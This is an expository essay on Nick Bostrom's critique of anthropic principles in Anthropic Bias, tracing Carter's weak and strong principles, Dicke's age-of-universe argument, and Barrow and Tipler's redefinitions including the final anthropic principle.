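# Nick Bostrom's critique of the anthropic principles in Anthropic Bias

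## Selection effects and the name "anthropic principle"

The term "anthropic principle" covers many statements about how the universe relates to its observers. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined it in a talk to the International Astronomical Union on 12 September 1973. *The Road to the Anthropic Principle* (Kragh, 2010) proposes that date as the principle's birthday. Carter meant the principle as advice about method: we can observe the universe only from places and times where observers can exist, so anyone reasoning from what we see has to allow for the possibility that it is a poor sample of what there is. Other writers later gave the same name to much bolder claims, including some about the purpose of the universe.

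In *Anthropic Bias*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) set out to build a general theory of how to reason from evidence of this kind. In the third chapter, *Anthropic Principles*, he considered whether any single short statement captures the idea, and concluded that none of the main candidates does. He found many of them confused. He thought Carter's was sound but too weak to connect cosmological theories with what astronomers observe, so he proposed his own rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption, to connect them.

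A selection effect is a bias that comes from the way someone collects data. Bostrom's opening example, from the physicist Arthur Eddington, is a catch of a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. If small fish slip through the net, the catch is no evidence that the pond lacks them. In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, made a more serious mistake of the same kind. It took the addresses for its election poll mainly from telephone books and car registries, missed many of the poor, and forecast a large win for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide.

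In both cases the bias comes from the instrument (the net or the mailing list). An observation selection effect instead arises because evidence needs an observer to gather it, so no evidence comes from places where there could be no observer. Bostrom defines this category rather narrowly. He quotes Francis Bacon's story of a man in a temple who is looking at a picture of sailors who made vows to the gods and survived shipwreck. The man asks where the painter has put those who made their vows and drowned. Bostrom counts this as an ordinary selection effect, because people on shore could have noticed that the sailors were missing. His test is whether modelling the case requires a special theory of observation selection effects. This test is slightly awkward because it relies on a theory the book has not yet developed, but the clear cases do not depend on it.

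### Carter's mousetrap

Carter's fullest explanation of how such a bias enters a calculation is in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (Carter 1983), which came ten years after the talk. The paper begins with an example that has nothing to do with observers.

Wheat is disappearing from a barn. On theory A, mice take a major share of it. On theory B, the thieves are almost all rats. The two theories look equally plausible at the start. The investigator sets a trap, and the first animal in it is a mouse. Call that evidence E. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the new odds between the theories:

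odds of A against B after E = odds before E × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

Here P(E | A) is the probability of catching a mouse first if theory A is true. Carter gave no figures, but suppose for illustration that nine in ten of the animals in the barn are mice if A is true, and one in ten if B is true. Then the fraction is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The odds on A move from 1:1 to 9:1, which gives it a probability of 90 per cent.

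But the trap was an ordinary mousetrap, too small for a rat, so anything it caught would be a mouse on either theory. Both probabilities are therefore close to 1, and so is the fraction. The odds stay at 1:1, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either theory. Carter adds that this holds unless mice are very rare. If theory B implied that the barn had hardly any mice, the trap would probably have stayed empty, and the catch itself would then count in favour of A.

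Bayes' rule is the same in both calculations. They differ in the probabilities that go into it, and Carter gave these separate names. The *ab initio* or original probability, P₀, is the one a theorist works out from the theory alone. The *a priori* or selected probability, Pₛ, also allows for how the observation came about. If S stands for all the conditions that the situation of observing imposes, then for any result X

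Pₛ(X) = P₀(X | S)

In the barn example, the original probability of a mouse on theory B is 0.1. Given S, that the animal is one the trap can hold, the probability rises to 1. Only this selected probability belongs in Bayes' rule. Carter's use of "a priori" can confuse a modern reader because his a priori probability already takes account of how the observer is placed, which is a fact about the world. Carter thought experimenters knew all this well and pure theorists tended to forget it. On his account, the only new element in the anthropic principle is a reminder that S has to include our limitations as living organisms as well as those of our instruments.

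### Life on Earth

Carter's next example has the same structure. Hypothesis A is that life commonly develops on habitable planets, and hypothesis B is that it very rarely does. The evidence is that life exists on Earth, the one clearly habitable planet we have been able to examine.

If astronomers picked a second habitable planet at random and found life there, the original probabilities would apply, and the discovery would favour A. Earth was not picked at random, because the first planet any observers examine is the one they live on, which has life whether life is common or rare. The selected probability of the evidence is therefore 1 on both hypotheses, so finding life on Earth does not change the odds. Carter notes that Francis Crick had spotted the same error in 1981 and, not knowing of a name for it, suggested "the statistical fallacy".

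Bostrom describes the case in much the same way and explicitly states a condition that matches Carter's remark about rare mice. The argument works only if both hypotheses make it likely that intelligent life arises somewhere. Our existence does count against a hypothesis that makes life so improbable that the whole cosmos would most likely have stayed lifeless, because that hypothesis predicts that there would be no observations.

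Bostrom also shows that a larger sample would not solve the problem. Suppose we could use telepathy to ask every intelligent being in the cosmos whether intelligent life had evolved on their planet. All of them would say yes. As long as we did not know how many had answered, or how many planets there were in total, we would learn no more from their answers than from the single case of Earth.

Some philosophers have resisted this conclusion. Bostrom cites Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White, who hold that the fact to be explained is that life evolved on *this* particular planet. That fact does seem more probable if life is common. In Carter's notation, the original probability that this planet has life differs between the two hypotheses, but the selected probability does not, because we could not have been here to examine a barren Earth. The dispute is over which probability is relevant,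 and Bostrom sides with Carter.

Allowing for a selection effect can also support a positive conclusion, as the second half of Carter's paper tries to show. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Sun can keep conditions favourable for about 10 billion. The processes behind these two figures are not directly related. If evolution typically needed far less time than the Sun allows, we should have expected to appear early. If it typically needed about as long as the Sun lasts, that would be a coincidence between unrelated quantities. If it typically needs far longer, most suitable planets never produce observers in time, and the few that do should be expected to produce them well into their star's life. Carter inferred that civilisations like ours are exceedingly rare. He called the evidence rather strong, though not watertight, and it depends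 on his judgement that the coincidence can be dismissed in advance as implausible.

### Fine-tuning, many universes and tautology

Most of the argument over anthropic principles is about cosmic fine-tuning, the apparent fact that the universe would have had no life if its physical constants or initial conditions had been slightly different. A common example is the early universe's rate of expansion. Slightly faster expansion would have thinned out matter before galaxies could form, and slightly slower expansion would have let the universe collapse soon after the big bang.

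One proposed explanation is that somebody or something designed the universe for life. The main rival is a world ensemble, or multiverse, which is a very large collection of universes, or of huge regions, with different constants and initial conditions. If the collection is varied enough, it probably includes some universes fit for life, and observers will find themselves only in those. Bostrom is explicit that this explanation requires the other universes to exist. Merely possible ones cannot explain the observation, just as an investigator cannot explain a catch of mice by pointing to rats that might have lived in the barn but never did.

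Critics have often dismissed the anthropic principle as a tautology, a statement that is true by its meaning alone. Carter, in his 2004 talk *Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, grants that some oversimplified versions are tautologies, such as the statement that life only exists where it can survive. Such statements can still be useful. It is trivially true that a mousetrap catches only what fits into it, yet the investigator who forgot this went from even odds to nine to one.

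### What is wrong with the name

*Anthropos* is Greek for "human being", but nothing in the reasoning above depends on being human. A civilisation of intelligent octopuses on another planet would have to make the same allowance when it asked how common life is. Carter wrote in 1983 that he would have chosen his words more carefully if he had guessed how widely people would adopt them, because the term suggests a principle about mankind only. By 2004 he thought it too late to change the term, but said that "anthropic" should include extraterrestrials with comparable intellectual capabilities. His reason was that someone who counts only human beings as observers has assumed from the start that an observer will be found where we are, and so can infer nothing from our position about the rest of the universe.

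In *Anthropic Principles*, Bostrom cites Carter's 1983 paper for three names Carter would have preferred: "the psychocentric principle", "the cognizability principle" and "the observer self-selection principle". The list is not quite accurate. In that paper, Carter offered "self-selection principle", without "observer", as a perhaps better name for the ordinary principle. He regretted not having used something like "the cognition principle" for the more contestable version that he called strong. "Cognizability principle" occurs only in passing, in a complaint about another author. "Psychocentric" does not occur there at all, and may come from some other text of Carter's. Kragh found the physicist Freeman Dyson writing of Carter's "principle of cognizability" in 1972, before "anthropic" existed. Bostrom's point that Carter regretted the name still stands, but his list obscures the fact that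 Carter had two replacements in mind for two different principles.

Bostrom says that the name has misled people, and he cites the philosopher George Gale, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the philosopher John Worrall. For Gale he gives only the reference, and it is hard to see how the name misled him. Gale (1981) introduced the subject to readers of *Scientific American* in *The Anthropic Principle*, under a summary line stating that the presence of life may "explain" the conditions that favour it. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because a selection effect can explain why we observe such conditions but not why they came about, though the line is still about life rather than humans. Carter objected to a different point, Gale's suggestion that the principle, together with the world ensemble, be promoted to a "reality" principle. Carter thought that science describes appearances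 and should leave reality to philosophers and theologians. Kragh calls the article thoughtful and philosophically informed.

The case against Gould is clearer. As Bostrom reads him, Gould attacked the anthropic principle in 1985 for being part of a project to put *Homo sapiens* back at the centre of creation. Bostrom reasonably finds this ironic. The apparent fit between the universe and life is the basis of the modern argument for a designer, and a selection effect working on a world ensemble could explain that fit without one. Carter had also presented the principle as a middle course between the old belief that we are central and the opposite dogma that our situation is typical in every respect.

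Bostrom also links Gould's misunderstanding to the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler, saying that their version of the principle encourages it by mentioning carbon-based life. Their book came out in 1986, a year after Gould's criticism, so Gould cannot have got the idea there. Bettini, in *Anthropic Reasoning in Cosmology*, likewise holds that talk of purpose became attached to the principle mainly after that book, whereas talk of many worlds had been there from the beginning. He allows a few notable exceptions but names only the physicist John Wheeler, who is a problem for his account. Wheeler chaired the 1973 session at which Carter introduced the term, and Kragh quotes him asking there whether man has a much more central part in the design of the universe than anyone had imagined. So Gould was wrong about Carter's principle, but the idea he disliked was raised at that session.

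A better name would not have satisfied every critic. Kragh describes a 1985 attack by the physicist Heinz Pagels, who objected mostly that anthropic arguments excuse physicists from the hard work of finding a fundamental explanation. That objection would apply equally to a "self-selection principle".

The word "principle" has also caused difficulties. Bettini reports that the astronomer Martin Rees thought it unfortunate and preferred to speak of "anthropic reasoning". The word lends authority to any claim that carries it, and Bostrom counted over thirty anthropic principles in the literature. Different authors had defined many of them in ways that are not equivalent, and sometimes the same author had done so on different occasions. Bostrom sorted them into three kinds. Some, including Carter's, express or purport to express an observation selection effect. Others state a speculative hypothesis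 about the world, such as that intelligence, once it has arisen, will never die out. The rest are too muddled or ambiguous to have a clear meaning.

Bostrom printed no full list, so readers cannot check the count against the chapter, and the sorting depends a good deal on how charitably one reads. He concedes this about Carter's own strong principle that the universe "must" admit observers. Depending on how strongly "must" is meant, the principle is either indisputably true or a large claim that needs support.

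## Carter's weak and strong principles

Carter's *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology* (1974) began as a talk at a 1973 meeting marking the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. Copernicus had taught cosmologists not to assume, without good reason, that we are at the centre of things. Carter objected that they had stretched this into a dogma that our situation cannot be privileged in any way. The extreme case was the steady-state theory, which assumed that the universe looks much the same from every place and at every time.

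Carter rejected the dogma because life needs special conditions, such as a suitable temperature and chemistry, and the universe changes over time and varies from place to place. So our situation has to be privileged in some respects, even if it is not central. His general anthropic principle is that what we can expect to observe "must be restricted by the conditions ...".

To illustrate the principle, Carter took three numerical coincidences from Hermann Bondi's textbook *Cosmology*, where Bondi had listed them as evidence for various exotic theories. Carter argued that ordinary physics could have predicted all three, one without any anthropic principle, one with a "weak" principle and one with a "strong" one.

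The coincidences are easiest to state in Planck units, which set Newton's gravitational constant, the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal to 1. In these units the proton's mass, m, is about 7.7 × 10⁻²⁰. Its square, about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, is the gravitational coupling constant, which measures the strength of gravity between two protons. Bondi's first coincidence is that all stars have masses within a power of ten or two of 1/m², which is about 2 × 10³⁸. The Sun's mass is 9 × 10³⁷. Standard theory explains this without reference to observers. A collapsing cloud of gas keeps breaking up until the pieces are small enough for ordinary gas pressure to support them, which happens at roughly this mass.

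### The age of the universe

The second coincidence concerns the age of the universe, and it had led the physicist Paul Dirac to propose that gravity changes over time. Kragh sets it out with two numbers that the physicist Robert Dicke used in 1961. One is the inverse of the gravitational coupling constant, 1/m², or about 2 × 10³⁸. The other is the universe's age T, counted in units of a very short time that depends on the proton's mass. In Planck units this is T × m, or about 10⁴². The two numbers differ by a factor of several thousand, which is little compared with their size. If they count as roughly equal, then

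T × m ≈ 1/m², so T ≈ 1/m³

The match is very rough. With modern values, 1/m³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁷ Planck units of time, or 4 million years, whereas the age of the universe is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ units, or 13.8 billion years. Carter claimed agreement only to within "a few powers of ten".

In 1937 Dirac had noticed a similar match between two slightly different numbers, both around 10³⁹, and thought it could not be an accident. He proposed that very large numbers in nature must always be connected in some simple way. But the universe gets older while 1/m² stays the same, so under ordinary physics the match holds only for a while. Dirac wanted it to hold always, so he concluded that the strength of gravity must fall in inverse proportion to the age of the universe.

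Dicke replied that we do not observe the universe at a random moment. Our bodies contain carbon and other elements that stars produce and then scatter when they die, so observers like us cannot exist until some stars have burned out. They also need a star that is still shining, so they are unlikely to exist long after most stars have died. The philosopher John Leslie's *Anthropic Prediction* puts these limits on the universe's age at roughly 10⁸ and 10¹² years. *A user's guide to the Anthropic Principle* (Lewis and Barnes, 2021) says we should not be surprised to find the universe older than a star's lifetime, but not too much older.

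Carter used ordinary physics to estimate that lifetime. He divided the energy in a typical star, whose mass is about 1/m², by the rate at which the star radiates it. Only about a hundredth of the energy is available, but this roughly cancels another factor, and the answer is again about 1/m³. So anyone who depends on a star's light should find Dirac's coincidence even if the strength of gravity never changes.

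The estimate is crude. It fits the heaviest stars, which last a few million years, but the Sun's lifetime of 10 billion years is about 6 × 10⁶⁰ Planck units. This barely weakens Dicke's argument, which depends on the universe's age matching the lifetime of stars like the Sun, and the two agree to within a factor of two.

In a short reply, Dirac said that habitable planets could exist only for a limited time on Dicke's view, whereas on his own view life need never end. He saw no decisive argument either way and preferred the theory that allowed endless life, though this preference is not evidence that gravity is weakening. Kragh connects the preference with private notes from 1933, in which Dirac called the endless future of the human race an article of faith.

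Carter used Dicke's argument to illustrate his weak anthropic principle (WAP). Under this principle, we must "be prepared to take account" of the fact that our location, including our position in time, is bound to be privileged, at least in that observers can exist there.

### Limits on the universe as a whole

Carter's weak anthropic principle (WAP) takes the universe as given and concerns where in it observers could be. His strong anthropic principle (SAP) applies similar reasoning to the universe's basic properties. It states that the universe and its fundamental parameters "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some point in its history.

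Carter's example starts from the result about stars. If observers appear only after about one stellar lifetime, the universe has to last at least that long, or about 1/m³. This restricts two parameters of the simple big bang model. One of them, κ, measures the curvature of space. The other, η, measures how many protons and neutrons there are for a given amount of radiation. If κ is positive, the universe eventually collapses, after a total lifetime of about η × m / κ^(3/2). Requiring this to be at least 1/m³ gives an upper limit:

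κ ≲ η^(2/3) × m^(8/3)

With a larger κ, the universe would have collapsed before observers could evolve. If κ is negative, the universe expands for ever, but κ cannot be too far below zero. Galaxies grow from slightly dense patches that stop expanding and fall together. If the expansion is too energetic, the patches never stop. This gives a limit on the other side:

−κ ≲ e⁴ × mₑ × η × m

where e and mₑ are the electron's charge and mass.

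Together the limits keep κ close to zero, and from this Carter derived the third coincidence on Bondi's list. Eddington had observed that the number of particles in the visible universe, about 10⁸⁰, is roughly 1/m⁴, the inverse square of the gravitational coupling constant. This too holds only to within a few powers of ten. The derivation works only if η is not much larger than it actually is, and Carter took the value of η from observation, so he did not derive Eddington's relation from our existence alone. He noted that η is close to the square root of m, a coincidence he found much more striking than the one he was explaining.

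Carter also thought that the two principles differed in what they could explain. A prediction from his WAP, such as Dicke's, could be a complete physical explanation. A prediction from his SAP would always leave a physicist somewhat dissatisfied, because someone might still find a deeper theory that fixes the parameters. It could become an explanation only "as a last resort", by supposing a world ensemble. Observers could exist in only some of the universes, which he called the cognizable subset. A physicist could then explain a feature by showing that every universe in that subset has it, or that most do, given some way of assigning probabilities to universes. Kragh writes that the weak principle needs an ensemble, but Carter said this of the strong one.

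This difference is justified because Dicke's argument compares our time with other times, which we know exist, while Carter's SAP compares our universe with other universes, and nobody knows whether there are any.

Carter's main example of such an explanation was the weakness of gravity. Heavy stars carry their energy outward mainly by radiation, and light ones mainly by convection, the churning of hot gas. If gravity were somewhat stronger, all ordinary stars would carry it mainly by radiation. Carter suggested that planets may form only around stars that go through a strongly convective phase, though he called the idea highly speculative. If so, observers would find themselves only in universes where gravity is weak. If most universes in the ensemble also have fairly strong gravity, observers should expect gravity to be about as strong as it can be while still allowing planets to form.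 Carter said he would prefer a deeper mathematical theory, but that physicists should take the ensemble seriously if every attempt at one failed.

### Bostrom's dilemma

In *Anthropic Principles*, Bostrom criticizes Carter's definitions but calls the notion itself, as Carter used it, "appropriate and productive". Critics had attacked the weak principle as an empty tautology and the strong one as wild speculation, and Bostrom thinks Carter's wording is vague enough to allow both readings.

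Carter's weak anthropic principle requires us to be prepared to take account of our location, but does not specify how. His strong anthropic principle is ambiguous because of the word "must". If "must" only marks an inference from our existence to a universe that allows observers, the principle is certainly true, but so trivial that its usefulness needs explaining. If "must" asserts a prior necessity, perhaps metaphysical or theological, the principle makes a real claim about the world, but Carter has given no reason to believe it.

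Bostrom's criticism of WAP is fair to the sentence he quotes but much less fair to the paper. The calculation about stars, which comes directly before that sentence, shows how to take account of our location. One asks how likely the coincidence is at a time when observers can exist, rather than at a random time. By 1983 Carter had turned this into the explicit formula for selected probabilities, so the criticism does not apply to his later account of WAP.

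The philosopher John Earman (1987), in *The Sap Also Rises*, argued that this needs no special principle at all. Standard Bayesian reasoning already requires us to use all our evidence, including the fact that we exist. Let C be the coincidence, L the fact that life like ours exists now, B the background evidence and H a theory. Then

P(C, L and B | H) = P(C | L, B and H) × P(L | B and H) × P(B | H)

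Given L, the coincidence is close to certain on both Dirac's theory and the ordinary one, so the first factor is about 1 for each. If the background evidence is also equally likely on both, C gives no reason to prefer Dirac's theory. Earman therefore regards WAP as a corollary of a truism about evidence. He adds that observers have no special role in it, since the existence of stars and planets with carbon chemistry, but no life, would give the same result in the calculation.

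Earman thinks people forget the middle factor, P(L | B and H). Two theories may differ in how probable they make life, which is the same proviso as Carter's remark about rare mice. Earman's example is the standard objection to the steady-state theory. In a steady-state universe, where new matter forms continually, nothing ties the time scale of the expansion to the lifetime of stars, so their rough agreement seems to favour the big bang theory. But a steady-state universe would probably contain many places fit for life, and a typical big bang universe might not. Suppose the steady-state theory gives the agreement a probability of 1 in 100 and makes life practically certain, while the big bang theory makes the agreement practically certain and gives life a probability of 1 in 100. The products are then equal, and this evidence favours neither theory.

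A related worry is that "observers" might include beings that do not depend on stars. If they can live at any time, Dicke's limits do not apply to them. Carter discussed this in 1983 and replied that we know we live on a planet near a star, so we can include that among the selection conditions. Someone could instead treat it as evidence to be explained. If most observers live in some other way, our situation is improbable, but it is equally improbable on Dirac's theory and on the ordinary one, unless weakening gravity somehow favours life near stars. Both methods therefore give the same comparison between the theories. This answers "how?" more definitely than anything in the 1974 paper.

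### Whether the strong principle is a tautology

The criticism of "must" is harder to answer. Leslie (1989), in *Universes*, held that Carter meant the word harmlessly, as when we say that the silverware is missing, so a burglar must have come. We infer the burglary from the missing silverware, without implying that it was inevitable. On this reading, Carter's SAP means only that the universe must allow observers, given that we exist, and not that observers were bound to appear.

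The 1974 paper supports this reading. Right after stating the principle, Carter paraphrases Descartes with "cogito ergo mundus talis est" ("I think, therefore the world is such as it is"). Descartes inferred from his thinking that he existed, and did not claim that his thinking had brought him into existence. The cosmologist George Ellis likewise reads the principle as a prediction that takes observers for granted, and treats the world-ensemble version separately, in *Editorial note to "Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology"* (2018).

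But Carter also called his SAP "rather more questionable" than his WAP, which is odd because the SAP is a tautology. Leslie had already complained in *Observership in Cosmology* (1983) that this "adds to the confusion". He thought that both principles were beyond question, but that using the SAP in an explanation was questionable because it assumes that some universes are unfit for observers. Carter probably meant this, but he didn't say it explicitly.

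Even if both principles are tautologies, they can be useful. *Anthropic Principles* quotes an example of Leslie's in which three sets of four lions go into a wood and only eleven lions come out. It is a tautology that three fours make twelve, yet it helps to explain why nobody should go into the wood, though only when combined with a fact about the lions. Bostrom accepts this and concludes that the truth of the principles is not in doubt, and that the open question is whether they apply to the world. On Leslie's reading, Carter's SAP would be true even if ours were the only universe, but it could not then help to explain fine-tuning.

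Leslie also described a "Superweak" principle. If intelligent life always depends on very improbable events, however hospitable the environment, then all observers evolved where those events happened. He cites Michael Hart's estimate that the chance of life starting on a suitable planet was probably below 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. Leslie allows for perhaps 10⁷ suitable planets in our galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies within sight, or about 10¹⁸ planets if other galaxies are similar. On Hart's figure, life would almost certainly have started on none of them. But in an infinite universe it would start somewhere, and any observers descended from it would find themselves on a planet where it had, so Hart's figure is compatible with our existence. Bostrom treats this principle as a special case of WAP, and notes that some unknown chemical process could make life far more likely than Hart thought.

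Leslie also argued that the difference between Carter's WAP and SAP is often only verbal. Suppose the universe repeatedly expands and collapses, at a different speed each time, and only a few speeds allow life. One person may call each cycle a new universe and apply the strong principle, while another may call it a later time in the same universe and apply the weak one. Bostrom agrees that on this reading the principles differ only in scope. That seems right about the logic, but it leaves out a difference in evidence, since we know that there are other times in our own cosmic history but not that there are other cycles.

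Earman presses this point by imagining a Cosmic Dart Board on which each point stands for a possible big bang universe, and a Creator who makes one of them real by throwing a dart at random. Suppose universes like ours cover a tiny part of the board. Since we are here, we can infer that the dart landed somewhere fit for observers, but our being here does not make that landing any less improbable. To remove the improbability, the Creator would have to aim, which is the design argument. If instead all possible universes are equally real, there was no throw and so no improbability to explain.

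This objection works against using Carter's SAP as an explanation when there is only one universe. Carter had in effect accepted that limit by saying that such an explanation needs an ensemble of universes. Earman also considers a single huge universe with many regions that have different properties. A selection effect would work there, but he points out that SAP then becomes a broader version of WAP. He also thinks this undercuts Carter's original aim of defending standard big bang cosmology without exotic additions, and in 1987 he saw no firm evidence that such regions exist.

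By 1983 Carter was unwilling to defend his SAP with as much conviction as his WAP. He was not sure that future theories would leave any fundamental parameters free to vary, or that unfamiliar forms of life would need the values that we need. He also said that SAP could make predictions only if combined with an ensemble, which he called "not particularly plausible", whereas in 1974 he had needed the ensemble only for explanations. His new wording, that our existence "imposes restrictions" on the general properties of the universe, is no clearer than "must". According to Leslie, Carter wrote in 1989 that the strong principle means the weak one combined with the hypothesis that an ensemble exists, which is a substantive claim and no longer a tautology. So Bostrom's charge of vagueness holds against all of Carter's statements of SAP, though it fails against his mature account of WAP.

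## The principles of Barrow and Tipler

In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), Barrow and Tipler introduced anthropic reasoning to a wide audience. They kept Carter's names for the weak and strong anthropic principles but redefined both, and they added a third, the final anthropic principle.

Their WAP is that the observed values of physical and cosmological quantities "are not equally probable". Two requirements restrict them: the universe has to contain places where carbon-based life can evolve, and it has to be old enough for this to have happened already. The definition is on page 16. (The web text of Bostrom's chapter has "p. 162" because a footnote mark has run into the page number.)

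Their SAP is that the universe must have properties that allow life to develop in it at some stage. They list three possible readings:

- There is one possible universe, and its design has the goal of producing and sustaining observers.
- Observers are necessary to bring the universe into being. This is the participatory anthropic principle (PAP), an idea of Wheeler's.
- Our universe could not exist without an ensemble of other, different universes.

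Their final anthropic principle (FAP) is that intelligent information-processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out.

### Carbon-based life

In *Anthropic Principles*, Bostrom first objects to the words "carbon-based" in Barrow and Tipler's weak anthropic principle (WAP). Observers made of other elements are logically possible, and they might observe values of physical quantities that do not suit carbon-based life. WAP could therefore be false. Bostrom concludes that Barrow and Tipler's position is inconsistent, because they also claim that WAP is a tautology.

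Bostrom gives no page for that claim, and it does not appear in the chapter where Barrow and Tipler define WAP. They write there that WAP is certainly not a "powerless" tautology. This could mean that it is a tautology with some power, which is roughly what Leslie thought of Carter's principles, but it is an odd way to call something a tautology. The science writer Martin Gardner had made the same claim in The New York Review of Books in May 1986, writing that Barrow and Tipler "readily admit" that WAP is a trivial tautology. Bostrom cites this review and may have taken the idea from it. In his reply there that December, Tipler denied that WAP was trivial.

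The charge of inconsistency therefore lacks support, and Bostrom's counterexample is also weaker than it looks. Just after the definition, Barrow and Tipler write that WAP would not necessarily restrict what non-carbon observers see, but that it does restrict what we see. On this reading, "observed" means "observed by us", so silicon-based observers are not a counterexample. The principle is still not a tautology, since we could conceivably discover that we are not carbon-based, but it is true given something we know about ourselves. Carter also relied on a fact about us in 1983, when he counted our living near a star among the selection conditions.

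Barrow and Tipler's main example extends Dicke's argument about the age of the universe to its size, which may seem far larger than life on one planet needs. Because the universe is expanding, its size depends on its age. A universe the size of a single galaxy would hold enough matter for a hundred billion stars, but would have been expanding for less than a year. They estimate that stars need over ten billion years to make and scatter the elements of life, so we should expect to see a universe at least ten billion light years across. This estimate is too high, because the heaviest stars burn out much sooner. Still, evolution on Earth took so long that we could not have seen a universe smaller than several billion light years.

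In his reply to Gardner, Tipler also offered a prediction that he and Barrow had derived from Carter's work on evolution. If human evolution depended on seven very improbable steps, Earth should stay habitable for less than an eighth of the 4.6 billion years that evolution took, or under 600 million more years. With eight steps, the limit is a ninth. Nobody knows the number of steps, so WAP yields this prediction only when combined with an assumption about biology.

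Bostrom's practical objection still holds. He wants to reason about theories that predict many observers who are not carbon-based, and a principle about carbon-based observers doesn't help with those. The restriction is also awkward for Barrow and Tipler, because the intelligent beings who live for ever under their final anthropic principle would have to be machines.

### Life, observers and the word "must"

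Barrow and Tipler's SAP mentions life where Carter's mentions observers. Bostrom points out that these are different, since there might be conscious, intelligent observers that neither reproduce nor have a metabolism. This example is a weak objection, because Barrow and Tipler define life in their last chapter in terms of information and computing, and a thinking machine could qualify. The difference matters more for life that includes no observers, since a universe that allowed only bacteria would satisfy their SAP but not Carter's.

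Bostrom also distinguishes a universe that must allow life from one that must contain it. Tipler wrote in 1982 that intelligent life must evolve somewhere in any physically realistic universe, and Barrow wrote in 1983 that the universe must contain life. Both statements imply that life exists, but a universe could have suitable laws and constants without life ever arising. The 1986 definition uses the word "allow", so these earlier papers do not count directly against it. Two pages later, however, Barrow and Tipler return to the stronger claim. When they introduce FAP, they suppose that SAP is true and that intelligent life "must come into existence", as though the second followed from the first. Both of Bostrom's distinctions therefore apply to the book.

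Bostrom's complaint that nobody has specified the force of "must" is also stronger here than against Carter, whose paper supports a harmless reading. Barrow and Tipler took Carter to mean that the universe could not have been structured differently, so they called his SAP more metaphysical and less defensible than his WAP. Their three readings give this necessity three sources: a designer's purpose, the universe's dependence on observers, and its dependence on other universes. Bostrom infers from their remarks on the last two that they had physical necessity in mind, but they do not settle the matter.

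Later writers disagree about how far Barrow and Tipler's principles depart from Carter's. Ellis considers their SAP essentially the same as Carter's of 1974. Lewis and Barnes think that Barrow and Tipler changed both principles, combining Carter's two into a new WAP and giving the "must" in SAP "full speculative licence". Ellis is right that the sentence defining SAP is very close to Carter's, but Lewis and Barnes are right about what Barrow and Tipler did with it.

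They are also right about WAP, though the change there is easier to miss and Bostrom does not discuss it. Carter's WAP concerned our location within the universe, while Barrow and Tipler's covers all physical quantities, including the constants. They use it to explain the constants by a collection of universes, only some of which allow life. Carter had reserved that explanation for his SAP. Once it was part of WAP, SAP would have been redundant unless it asserted something more, which may be why Barrow and Tipler gave it meanings Carter never intended.

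### Design, ensembles and quantum measurement

Bostrom largely sets the three readings aside because they have little to do with selection effects. He is plainly right about the design reading. Barrow and Tipler themselves call it religious and see no way to prove or disprove it.

SAP can help to explain fine-tuning only if there are other universes, so the ensemble reading seems more relevant. But the explanation's need for other universes does not imply that our universe needs them in order to exist. Somebody winning a lottery is less surprising if millions of people bought tickets, but the winning ticket would have existed without the others. Barrow and Tipler found support for this reading in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. Even if correct, that interpretation describes what exists,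 whereas a selection effect concerns which part of it we can see.

PAP also comes from quantum mechanics. Before a measurement, the theory often describes a particle as in a mixture of possible states. On one traditional account, measurement makes the mixture "collapse" into a single state. In 1939 Fritz London and Edmond Bauer proposed that this happens when the result registers in an observer's consciousness. In 1977 Wheeler asked whether observers bring the universe itself into being. As Earman notes, Wheeler did not advocate the idea, and called it "too frail a reed to stand either advocacy or criticism".

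Earman has two objections to turning this idea into a principle. The first is that anthropic theorists appeal to the many-worlds interpretation when they want an ensemble of universes, but the main purpose of that interpretation is to do without wave function collapse, so they cannot also rely on observers to cause it. Bostrom describes how Barrow and Tipler in effect avoid this clash by imposing a condition on the quantum description of all universes together, which removes every branch without intelligent life. For example, a universe that fell back in on itself before life could evolve would not exist. But the idea was appealing because observers seemed to play a special part in measurement. Without wave function collapse they play no such part, and the condition is simply an assumption.

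The second objection is stronger. Even the account of measurement most favourable to PAP, on which conscious observers cause collapse, does not support it. On that account, certain changes would never happen without observers, but there would still be a world without those changes. Earman adds that the world is no more real after a collapse than before, and has just as many unrealised possibilities. For instance, when an electron's vertical spin becomes definite, its horizontal spin becomes indefinite.

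### The final principle and the Omega Point

Barrow and Tipler argue for FAP from SAP. They say that if intelligent life had to arise but died out before it had any large effect on the universe, it would be hard to see why it had to arise at all. This argument assumes that life had to arise for the sake of something it would do later, and only the design reading of SAP gives any reason to think so.

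Bostrom calls FAP "pure speculation" and thinks that calling it a principle makes it look like something better. Barrow and Tipler had already warned that both SAP and FAP were "quite speculative" and that neither was a well-established principle of physics. His criticism of the name is therefore fair, but they did not present FAP as established. Gardner was ruder in The New York Review of Books, where he proposed the name "Completely Ridiculous Anthropic Principle", or CRAP. He quoted the book's last lines, in which life eventually controls all matter and stores an infinite amount of information, and a footnote suggesting that a theologian might call such life omnipotent, omnipresent and omniscient.

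Tipler replied that FAP only supposes that the laws of physics allow intelligent life to continue forever, and that physicists can test this. Life made of organic molecules is doomed, either by cold and proton decay in a universe that keeps expanding, or by heat in one that collapses. Machines might survive, but only if the universe is closed, meaning that space is finite and curves back on itself like the surface of a sphere, and if the masses of elementary particles follow a certain mathematical pattern. Gardner replied only, "I'm speechless."

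That did not address Tipler's point that FAP, unlike the other principles, leads to testable predictions. Earman accepts this point but objects that the tests can only count against FAP. A failed prediction would refute it, while a successful one would support only the claim that life *will* never die out, not FAP's other claim that life *must* arise. Even that support would be slight, since a closed universe is necessary but far from sufficient for Tipler's kind of survival.

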